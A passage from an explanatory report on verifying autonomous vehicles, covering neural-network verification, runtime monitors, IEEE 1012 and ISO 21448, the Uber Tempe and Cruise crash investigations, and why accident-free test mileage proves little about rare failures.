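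Fisher and colleagues recommend building the high-level part as a "rational agent", software that represents its goals and beliefs explicitly, so that engineers can verify why it chose an action as well as what it did. A car may break the speed limit, they note, because it has the wrong limit stored or because speeding seems the only way to avoid a crash. For the shuttle, recorded beliefs would show engineers where to look for a fault. If it drove at someone after recording that the road was clear, the fault is probably in perception, but if it had recorded a person ahead and kept going, the decision logic is wrong.

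### Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network starts with the trained network and a rule that defines which outputs are permitted for a range of inputs. A solver then proves that the rule holds for every input in the range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The most common rule is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the answer. Let x₀ be an image that people have labelled as a pedestrian, let fₖ(x) be the network's score for label k on image x, and let p be the label "pedestrian". The network is robust around x₀ if:

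**for every image x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, fₚ(x) > fₖ(x) for every label k ≠ p**

Here i indexes the colour values in the image, and ε is the most that any of them may change. If the values range from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each may move up or down by one step on the usual 256-level scale. Even for a tiny colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, this allows about 10³⁸⁷⁰ images, too many to test one by one.

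Solvers avoid this by working with bounds. A toy network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, shows how. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Another outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the rule is that the total must never exceed 1.5. Taken separately, each neuron can reach 1, so the solver can only bound the total at 2, which is too loose to prove the rule. It then splits the range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero and the other outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, which proves the rule. The best solvers use tighter bounds and may need a huge number of splits.

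In an early test in 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of 45 small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

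Solvers have since become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report a contest among seven solvers, which α,β-CROWN won. Its developers had added a technique that could more than halve the running time on some control problems. It won again in 2026, when there were 13 solvers, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds. Its 2026 results varied widely between tasks:

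| Task | Network or image size | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photograph classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detection | 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classification by small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
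| Classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Seven layers | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters, the values set during training, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the solver proved every VGG16 query. It left 77 queries undecided on the transformers, which have a more complicated design that today's language models also use. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. However, the people who set the problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other tasks.

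ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to specify because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write rules about aircraft in general. For images, most rules cover only small changes to one labelled photograph. The transformer queries allowed each colour value to change by a single step. Another set of problems concerned camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the shuttle's camera moves when a passenger sits down.

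Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe two classifiers of small photographs, trained to withstand changes of two colour steps. The narrower one correctly classified 83.5 per cent of test images, and a solver proved robustness for 66.0 per cent. The wider one correctly classified 85.4 per cent, but the solver proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent because it ran out of time more than twice as often. A hospital choosing between them would have to weigh higher average accuracy against stronger evidence of robustness.

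A promising way to cover more than one photograph is to join the network to an image generator. In one set of contest problems, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network then estimates the distance from that image. The estimate must stay close to the true distance across a whole range of scenes, which is much nearer to what the shuttle needs. The winning solver proved 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one undecided. Such a proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to wheelchairs if the generator never draws one.

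Engineers also have to trust the solver. In the main track, α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect result, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. A two-person team built Vibecheck in two months using an AI coding tool, and it came second without a penalty. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the shuttle's computer rounds its numbers, so their results may differ near a boundary. The organisers eventually want solvers to supply proofs that a separate program can check, so that it matters less who or what wrote the solver.

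*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, notes that these techniques do not yet scale to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that plan experiments there. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) predicts that engineers will need a mixture of formal methods, simulation and testing for cameras.

### Monitors with a fallback

Runtime monitoring compares live data from the shuttle with a rule. Engineers only have to recognise when something has gone wrong, not foresee every situation. Monitoring proves nothing about future trips. Its value depends on whether it detects the problem in time and what the shuttle does next.

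Detecting a missed pedestrian is harder than detecting weak brakes. The monitor has to locate people, which is the detector's job, so a monitor that uses the same camera will probably miss the same people. The bumper scanner helps because it does not need to recognise a person. But if it detects someone only 50 feet away when the shuttle is on wet leaves, the shuttle cannot stop in time. With the usual half-second delay, it hits that person at about four miles per hour.

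Leahy and colleagues use braking to show why a fallback also needs verification. A monitor can establish that a vehicle is slowing less than it should, but not whether it should brake earlier, stop altogether or avoid hazardous conditions. Suppose the shuttle's deceleration on wet leaves falls from 3.3 to 2.2 feet per second every second. From twelve miles per hour, it now needs 89 feet to react, brake and leave a ten-foot gap, but the detector's range is 66 feet. At nine miles per hour it needs only 56 feet, so slowing down would keep it within the rule. Stopping immediately would not necessarily be safer, because the shuttle could block the ambulance entrance.

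A fallback that only slows and stops the shuttle is much simpler than the full driving software, so engineers can verify it more thoroughly. However, a cautious monitor will also stop the shuttle for blowing leaves and litter, and staff who tire of false alarms may ask the company to make the monitor less sensitive.

A monitor may miss some problems. Engineers can train one to flag inputs unlike the training data, such as the first snowy image. Leahy and colleagues point out that neither this technique nor ordinary monitoring is designed to reveal that the system's model of the world has become wrong. If the hospital moves a crossing, every camera image may look normal while the shuttle's map is out of date.

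### Matching methods to layers of decisions

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles rapid, low-level responses to the surroundings. The rules layer follows explicit instructions. The principles layer applies more general priorities in situations that the rules do not cover, or where the system may have good reason to break a rule. Their examples from aviation are the autopilot, the rules of the air and airmanship.

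The layers need not be separate pieces of software. But if designers do keep low-level control apart from high-level decisions, engineers can use a different verification method for each. For the shuttle, a sensible division would be:

| Layer | Shuttle example | Most useful methods | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Steering within the lane and braking smoothly | Track tests, simulation, monitoring, and proofs about small networks | Conditions that the tests and models left out |
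| Rules | Stopping for a reported pedestrian | Model checking | Whether the report is true |
| Principles | Crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass | Model checking of the priorities, and human review of simulated cases | Whether the priorities give an acceptable answer in a new situation |

The principles layer is the hardest to verify because it is meant for situations nobody described in advance. Engineers can prove that the software follows its order of priorities, for instance that it never chooses an action it predicts will injure someone when the alternative is merely unlawful. But they cannot prove in the same way that its prediction of injury is accurate, or that the hospital would agree with its choice.

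This framework has no layer for perception, although all three of its layers depend on it. If the detector misses a patient, the shuttle can follow its rules and principles perfectly while acting on false information. The division into layers also does little to help verify a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because there are no separate rules for a model checker to examine. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) addresses this "end-to-end" steering and aims to prove how it behaves in conditions that nobody has driven in.

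### Stretching IEEE 1012 to trained models

IEEE 1012-2004 has no tasks specifically for trained networks, but it does deal with software whose documents are missing. Annex D gives advice on reused software, which includes commercial products and code written for another project. It allows a project to replace a standard task if the substitute satisfies the same criteria. IEEE lists the options in order of preference:

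1. Substitute tasks, such as black-box testing, in which checkers examine outputs without looking inside.
2. Other sources of information, such as operating history, audits and interviews.
3. Reverse engineering of the requirements, design or code.
4. Comparison with a prototype or an earlier system.
5. A combination of circumstantial evidence, including engineering judgement.

This annex fits fairly well if the shuttle company buys a ready-trained detector, which is a commercial product, perhaps designed for cars, whose supplier may not release its training records. A detector that the company trains itself is not reused software, and it has no detailed design document because nobody could have written one. The annex therefore applies to it only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable because the checkers face much the same gap.

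Black-box testing transfers best to systems that make their own decisions. IEEE suggests deriving requirements from the user's manual and testing against them, and a supplier's description of where its detector works could serve the same purpose. IEEE also recommends limit checks in the surrounding software to block erroneous data. These checks would catch a pedestrian reported at minus three feet, or one who jumps forty feet between images, but not a missed pedestrian, because a report of no pedestrian is valid data.

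Operating history is useful if the earlier surroundings resemble the new ones. IEEE warns that differences between an old system and a new one could cause errors that never appeared in the old one, as happened on Ariane 5. For example, a detector's long record on motorways may include very few patients in hospital gowns, which would make it weak evidence of how well the detector works in a hospital.

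Reverse engineering transfers poorly to trained networks. IEEE expects checkers to recover readable code from a finished program and then perform the standard's usual tasks on it. With a trained network, the checkers may already have every weight and every line of arithmetic, but they still lack an explanation of what the weights mean. They could instead build a simpler model from records of the detector's behaviour and check that. Fisher and colleagues warn, in a related setting, that a model built from recorded runs supports conclusions only about the behaviour in those records.

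Comparing the detector's output with a second detector's would reveal some mistakes. IEEE considers it unlikely that two independent sources will produce similar errors, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs gives reason to doubt this. Two detectors trained on the same photographs are even less independent, and both may fail on whatever the photographs omit.

The last option is the most troubling for a level 4 component. If the checkers cannot perform V&V at the appropriate level, IEEE lets the project rely on circumstantial evidence if it recognises the risk and accounts for it in its plans. A company could do this and still know very little about how its detector behaves in the dark. In 1997 the NRC refused to endorse IEEE's procedure for existing software as a way to accept commercial products, which suggests that a strict regulator would want more.

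IEEE's rule for tools that insert or translate code could be stretched to cover the whole training pipeline, the series of programs that turns labelled images into a detector. The scripts that resize images and attach labels would then be level 4, like the training program. Most of these scripts are ordinary programs, so the standard's usual tasks apply. For example, a checker might find that a resizing script crops the edges of each image, removing many of the people standing at the kerb.

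This rule works better for compilers than for training. A compiler translates source code that already expresses what the program should do, so engineers can compare its output with that source. A training program works only from examples, and it can run without fault and still produce a detector that fails to detect wheelchairs. Much of what a programmer would put in source code is in the training data, which IEEE's 2004 description of software does not mention.

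A project could give the training data the same integrity level as the detector and trace requirements to that data. The requirement "Detect people in wheelchairs" would be linked to a set of training images, a separate set of test images and a measured result. If the training set contained only twelve wheelchairs, the checkers would report an anomaly before anyone trained the detector. The trace would give the checkers specific data and results to inspect, but it would not explain how the network works or show that the list of requirements is complete.

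The tool rule has another gap. A solver that checks a network neither inserts nor translates code, so the rule does not give it the detector's integrity level. Yet if the company relies on the solver's proofs in place of tests, a false proof could let a dangerous detector into service. The company should either check the solver as thoroughly as the detector or use one whose proofs a simpler program can check.

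## Finding out whether the requirements are right

Even a correct proof that the pedestrian detector meets its requirement is of little use if the requirement is wrong. Wrong requirements are harder to find when there is no driver, because the requirements have to cover things that nobody needed to write down for a human.

### Replacing the driver's judgement

The specification for an ordinary hospital minibus covers brakes, doors and lights. It contains nothing about waiting for a patient on crutches to sit down, or slowing near a child who has dropped a toy, because the hospital relies on the driver to do these things. Fisher and colleagues describe automation as delegation in stages, in which people first hand over control of a machine's operations and later the duty to follow the rules while operating it.

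Some of those rules are laws, which legislators wrote for people. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes a California rule that requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and slow down or take other necessary action. The shuttle's developers might turn this into a limit of six miles per hour whenever someone is on a crossing within 60 feet, but a lawyer and the people who use the crossing would have to judge whether that amounts to due care. The answer can also differ between countries. Fisher and colleagues note that in Germany, when they wrote, drivers were not allowed to break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations.

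Courtesy is harder to write down as a requirement. A human driver goes when a porter waves them through, but ignores a teenager who makes the same gesture as a joke. The developers have to decide whose gestures the shuttle will obey. If it obeys nobody's, the shuttle and the porter may each wait for the other to move.

Engineers used to deal with legal and ethical properties at design time, outside verification. Leahy and colleagues argue that this no longer works when a system's own decisions determine whether it acts legally, so engineers have to turn these properties into requirements on its behaviour. More people also have a stake in the result, including bystanders who never chose to use the system.

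If the shuttle is required to behave as a reasonable human driver would, people may still disagree about what that driver would do and whether a machine with faster reactions should have to do better.

### Hazards nobody listed

Fisher and colleagues find that current approaches to certification often assume that the set of hazards is finite, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. If all three assumptions hold, engineers can list the hazards, rate them and reduce each one. The assumptions are nearly true for a hospital lift. The cable can fail, the doors can trap someone or the car can stop between floors, but new kinds of accident are rare.

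On the campus road, engineers can keep the list finite only by using broad categories. "Collision with a person" is one entry, but it covers a person knocked aside, a person on the bonnet and a person under the wheels. A response that suits one of these cases could kill the person in another. Dividing the category more finely solves that problem but adds entries, with no natural stopping point.

Engineers can fail to identify a hazard beforehand for two reasons. Sometimes nobody knows about it, which Leahy and colleagues expect particularly when a system works in a setting it was not designed for or when its presence changes that setting. At other times, people outside the engineering team know about the hazard, but nobody thinks to ask them. For example, ground staff may have seen a landing air ambulance blow laundry sheets across the road. More imagination during design might help with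 the first problem, but the second requires engineers to talk to people such as the ground staff.

The hazard list also changes. A new clinic may bring more blind patients to the campus, or electric scooters may become popular. If the shuttle keeps learning in service, its own behaviour also becomes a source of new hazards. Fisher and colleagues warn that insisting on the old assumptions would rule out autonomous systems in all but the most static surroundings. The practical alternative is to keep the list but treat it as incomplete and look for missing hazards.

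### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, organises this search. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or safety when nothing has broken. Even then, a vehicle can cause harm because its specification left something out, its sensors or algorithms were not good enough, or people misused it in a foreseeable way. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

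ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A visitor uses the marked crossing in daylight and the shuttle stops | Low sun blinds the camera as a visitor crosses |
| Unknown | Porters get a new uniform, which the detector happens to recognise | A sheet blown by a helicopter hides a patient, and nobody has considered it |

Developers reduce the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting its use. For example, they could add a sensor that works in low sun, or stop the service for that hour. They have to search for scenarios in the unknown hazardous group, and each one they find moves into the known group, where they can deal with it. They aim to make the remaining risk in both groups acceptably low, since nobody can prove that the unknown group is empty.

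Its size is also hard to estimate. One approach is the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers record *N* encounters and *n* types of encounter appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is roughly *n*/*N*. For example, if the shuttle has 10,000 encounters with people during a trial and 30 types appear once, the chance of a new type is about 0.3 per cent per encounter. At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet about four new types a week. Most might be harmless, and the figure depends on how finely the engineers define a type, but they would have good reason not to call the catalogue complete.

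### Searching for missing requirements

In systems-theoretic process analysis, a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed, engineers consider how each command a controller can give could cause harm. The command may be missing when needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. For the command "leave the stop", a late departure blocks the ambulance entrance, and an early one could drag a passenger whose coat is caught in the door. To prevent the second case, engineers add a requirement to check the doors for trapped clothing. The method is good at finding dangerous actions by a system that is working normally, but people still have to imagine the circumstances that make those actions dangerous.

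Defining the operational design domain shortens the list of hazards by excluding some conditions, but each exclusion creates new requirements. If the shuttle does not run in snow, the hospital needs another way to move patients, and a person or system has to recognise when the snow is too heavy. Engineers also need to validate the definition, because a domain described as "campus roads in daylight" may omit what matters most, such as the crowd that crosses the road at every change of shift. They can find such omissions by watching the road during a shift change.

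Engineers use a scenario catalogue to turn such observations into tests. They often describe a scenario first in words, then as ranges of values and finally as exact values. "A visitor steps out from behind a parked van" might become a walking speed of two to eight feet per second and a starting distance of 20 to 80 feet, and then a single test at four feet per second and 35 feet. Accident records are a useful source of scenarios, but they leave out the many accidents that human drivers avoided by using judgement and those that only a driverless vehicle would cause.

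In a field trial, the shuttle runs on the real route, usually with a safety driver. Each time the driver intervenes, the reason may reveal a missing requirement. If the driver brakes for a patient who looks confused and nobody records why, the trial appears to have gone well and the company learns nothing from the intervention. Developers can also run the software in "shadow mode", in which a human drives and engineers compare the human's choices with those the software would have made. This is safer, but engineers cannot see how people would react to the software's driving.

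Consultation brings in knowledge that engineers lack. Blind patients can explain that they listen for an engine, which an electric shuttle does not have. But different groups may want incompatible things. Ambulance crews may want the shuttle to clear the road at once, while frail passengers may want it never to move before they sit down. No test can settle that conflict, so the hospital has to choose. It should record its reason so that later engineers do not mistake the choice for an oversight.

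### Validating the simulator

A bad requirement can pass every simulated test, because a simulator leaves out whatever its designers did not know about. How realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. Engineers can test whether the decision software obeys the right priorities by giving it a list of objects and positions, without generating any pictures, but they need realistic glare, shadows and rain to test the camera and detector. A simulator is therefore valid only for a particular use and range of conditions.

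Engineers usually begin with the parts of the simulation. They compare simulated braking with measurements from the track, simulated sensor readings with recordings from the real sensors, and simulated walking with video of people on the campus. They adjust the models to fit some of these data and set the rest aside. Then they simulate whole encounters that they also stage on the track, and check whether the results agree within tolerances they chose beforehand. The staged encounters should not be ones they used to adjust the models, because a model can match those and still fail on new ones.

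Averages can mislead in this comparison, so for a safety requirement engineers need to compare the worst results as well as the typical ones. Suppose they stage 200 stops on wet leaves, and the average gap to the dummy is 10.8 feet on the track and 10.9 feet in the simulator. The simulated gaps range from 10.4 to 11.4 feet, while the real ones range from 8.7 to 12.6, perhaps because the simulator spreads the leaves evenly and real leaves lie in patches. The real shuttle therefore sometimes breaks the ten-foot rule, which never happens in the simulator.

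Human behaviour is the hardest part of the model to validate. Video from before the trial shows how people walk in front of a minibus with a driver, but they may behave differently once they learn that the shuttle always stops. The engineers therefore have to compare the model with new observations after the service starts.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by replaying recordings of real sensor data through new software. But once the new software would have braked or steered differently, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have detected.

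### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

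| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
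| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared.

The requirements had several faults. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report adds that the software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Adding the missing goal might therefore not have saved the victim without better classification or a rule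 to keep the tracking history.

This hazard was known. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such crossings. A brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The pedestrian was breaking the law, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. But a requirement that covers only lawful pedestrians leaves out likely behaviour, regardless of who would be at fault.

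Uber had also designed the system to wait for one second after detecting an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the system then could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

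A rough calculation shows the effect of this choice. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software identified the emergency. Braking immediately at the system's limit of 0.71 g, with the force building up as quickly as Uber later allowed, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 23 miles per hour. With the original limit on how quickly the force could build up, the impact speed would have been about 35 miles per hour. That limit, which looks like a requirement for smooth driving, was therefore also a safety requirement.

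The perception software failed at a task it was supposed to perform, although the system reported no sensor or system failures. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding.

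Uber's design depended on an attentive operator, much as Boeing's had depended on a pilot reacting quickly, so the operator's role was also a requirement that needed validation. The NTSB cites research consistently showing that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and they tend to get worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

Better oversight could have exposed that weakness. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the company had removed the second operator from each car about five months earlier. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary and did not need the regulator's approval.

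After the crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through newer software. It reported that the software would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before it. A car traveling at 44 miles per hour could stop in that distance by braking at about a quarter of a g, so the conclusion that it would have avoided the crash does not depend on a perfect model of hard braking. But Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, so the replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

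Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, then recreated the encounter on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed, which supports the simulations. Uber later changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

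### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian who had crossed against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

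Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that the car moved again because its software wrongly identified a side impact. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position.

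Mistaking the collision for a side impact and the map error were failures of execution. Just before the collision, the laser sensors used to locate the impact could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. A side camera recorded her legs throughout the dragging, but the software never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 addresses.

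The requirement itself was also dangerous. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable road user, and responded as it would to a person struck by the side of the car. Even a correctly identified side impact could leave someone trapped near a wheel, yet the rule allowed the car to drive away without human confirmation. Exponent calls the misidentification the root cause, but correcting it would not have fixed the requirement.

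Cruise intended the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. If engineers had analysed the command "pull over" as they might analyse "leave the stop", they could have identified the possibility of a person under the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or have a safety driver on board. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. A rule to wait would need validation too, since the connection might fail or the car might have stopped beside a fire.

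People disagree more about whether the car should have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. The car sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

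Koopman is less forgiving, partly because the industry promotes its cars as reacting faster than people. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. Earlier, the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. She was, but Koopman considers the acceleration a possible violation of California's rule on due care. These are good reasons to require a car to slow down when someone is stranded in the next lane, whatever an average driver would have done.

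Oversight failed mainly after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems interfered in several meetings and nobody explained the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated whether Cruise's cars were appropriately cautious around pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled the software and acknowledged in its filing with NHTSA that the car had pulled over "rather than remaining stationary".

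Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Neither commissioned investigation covered Cruise's wider safety processes, and the published version of Exponent's report redacts much of its account of the pullover rules. The two reports therefore do not establish whether anyone at Cruise had asked, before the cars went into service, what would happen if a car hit someone and that person was underneath it.

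## What test mileage and operating hours can prove

An analysis finds only the hazards that somebody thinks of. If a company runs the shuttle for long enough and counts the accidents, the count also includes accidents from hazards that nobody foresaw. But serious accidents are rare even among poor drivers, so it can take a very long time before a clean record is good evidence that the shuttle is safe.

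### The length of an accident-free test

Suppose the shuttle has a probability r of an accident in each hour, and one hour has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through one hour safely is 1 − r, and through T hours is (1 − r)ᵀ, which is very close to e^(−rT) when r is small.

The hospital wants evidence that the accident rate is below some limit, so let r be that limit. A shuttle at or above the limit would complete the test without an accident with a probability of at most e^(−rT). The company chooses a test long enough to reduce that probability to 1 − C, where C is the confidence it wants:

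**e^(−rT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / r**

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below a given limit, a test must run without an accident for about three times the average interval between accidents at that limit, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. If one shuttle runs for ten hours a day and has no accident in a year, the company can claim with the same confidence only that the shuttle averages fewer than about three accidents a year.

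Leahy and colleagues give the more demanding example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Showing that a vehicle meets this requirement takes about 3.0 million accident-free hours. Driving that long would take 100 vehicles 3.4 years if they ran nonstop, and closer to seven years because only daylight hours count. Leahy and colleagues object that gathering this much data would mean using unverified vehicles on real roads for years. They recommend deriving requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together achieve the target.

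Even a vehicle with half the permitted accident rate would probably fail the test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million hours without an accident. The company could plan a test that allows one accident, but would then need 4.7 million hours for the same confidence.

### When the formula holds

The formula assumes a constant accident rate, which a software update or a change in traffic can alter. It also assumes that failures in different hours are independent, but fog can obscure the view of every camera in a fleet at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependence by treating the probability of a failure immediately after another as a separate unknown.

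The test must also represent the way people will use the vehicle. A hundred shuttles running day and night through July would accumulate 74,400 hours without driving in snow, and adding more shuttles would not change that. If a safety driver on board sometimes brakes, the results are for the shuttle and driver together, and the company cannot simply apply them to the shuttle alone.

### Road deaths and one-in-a-billion failures

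*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. It calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. The mileage figures in the table come from that study and assume an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Limit to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Failure-free test | Time for 100 vehicles without pause |
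|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| 1 accident per million hours | 3.0 million hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3.0 billion hours | 3,400 years |

A large company can therefore gather useful evidence about injuries fairly quickly, but evidence about deaths takes much longer. The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the vehicles do have fatal crashes but are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take their fleet some 500 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion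 miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes in the meantime. In the United States it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

No practical test can show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

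Programmers correct the faults they find during testing, so the failure rate falls. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement to predict the rate after the latest correction. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

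Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and another long run seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it has not.

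Engineers can reach the target by combining less reliable parts if those parts fail independently. For example, two separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 flights would then both fail on the same flight only once in ten billion flights. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish this independence at such low failure rates, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason not to assume it.

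A program could be safe enough to meet the target of one failure per billion hours even if no one could demonstrate it by testing. The target may also be reasonable. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They note that the aviation requirement excluded software faults. The difficulty of measuring such rates helps explain why DO-178C sets objectives for how developers produce and check software.

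### Starting from earlier evidence

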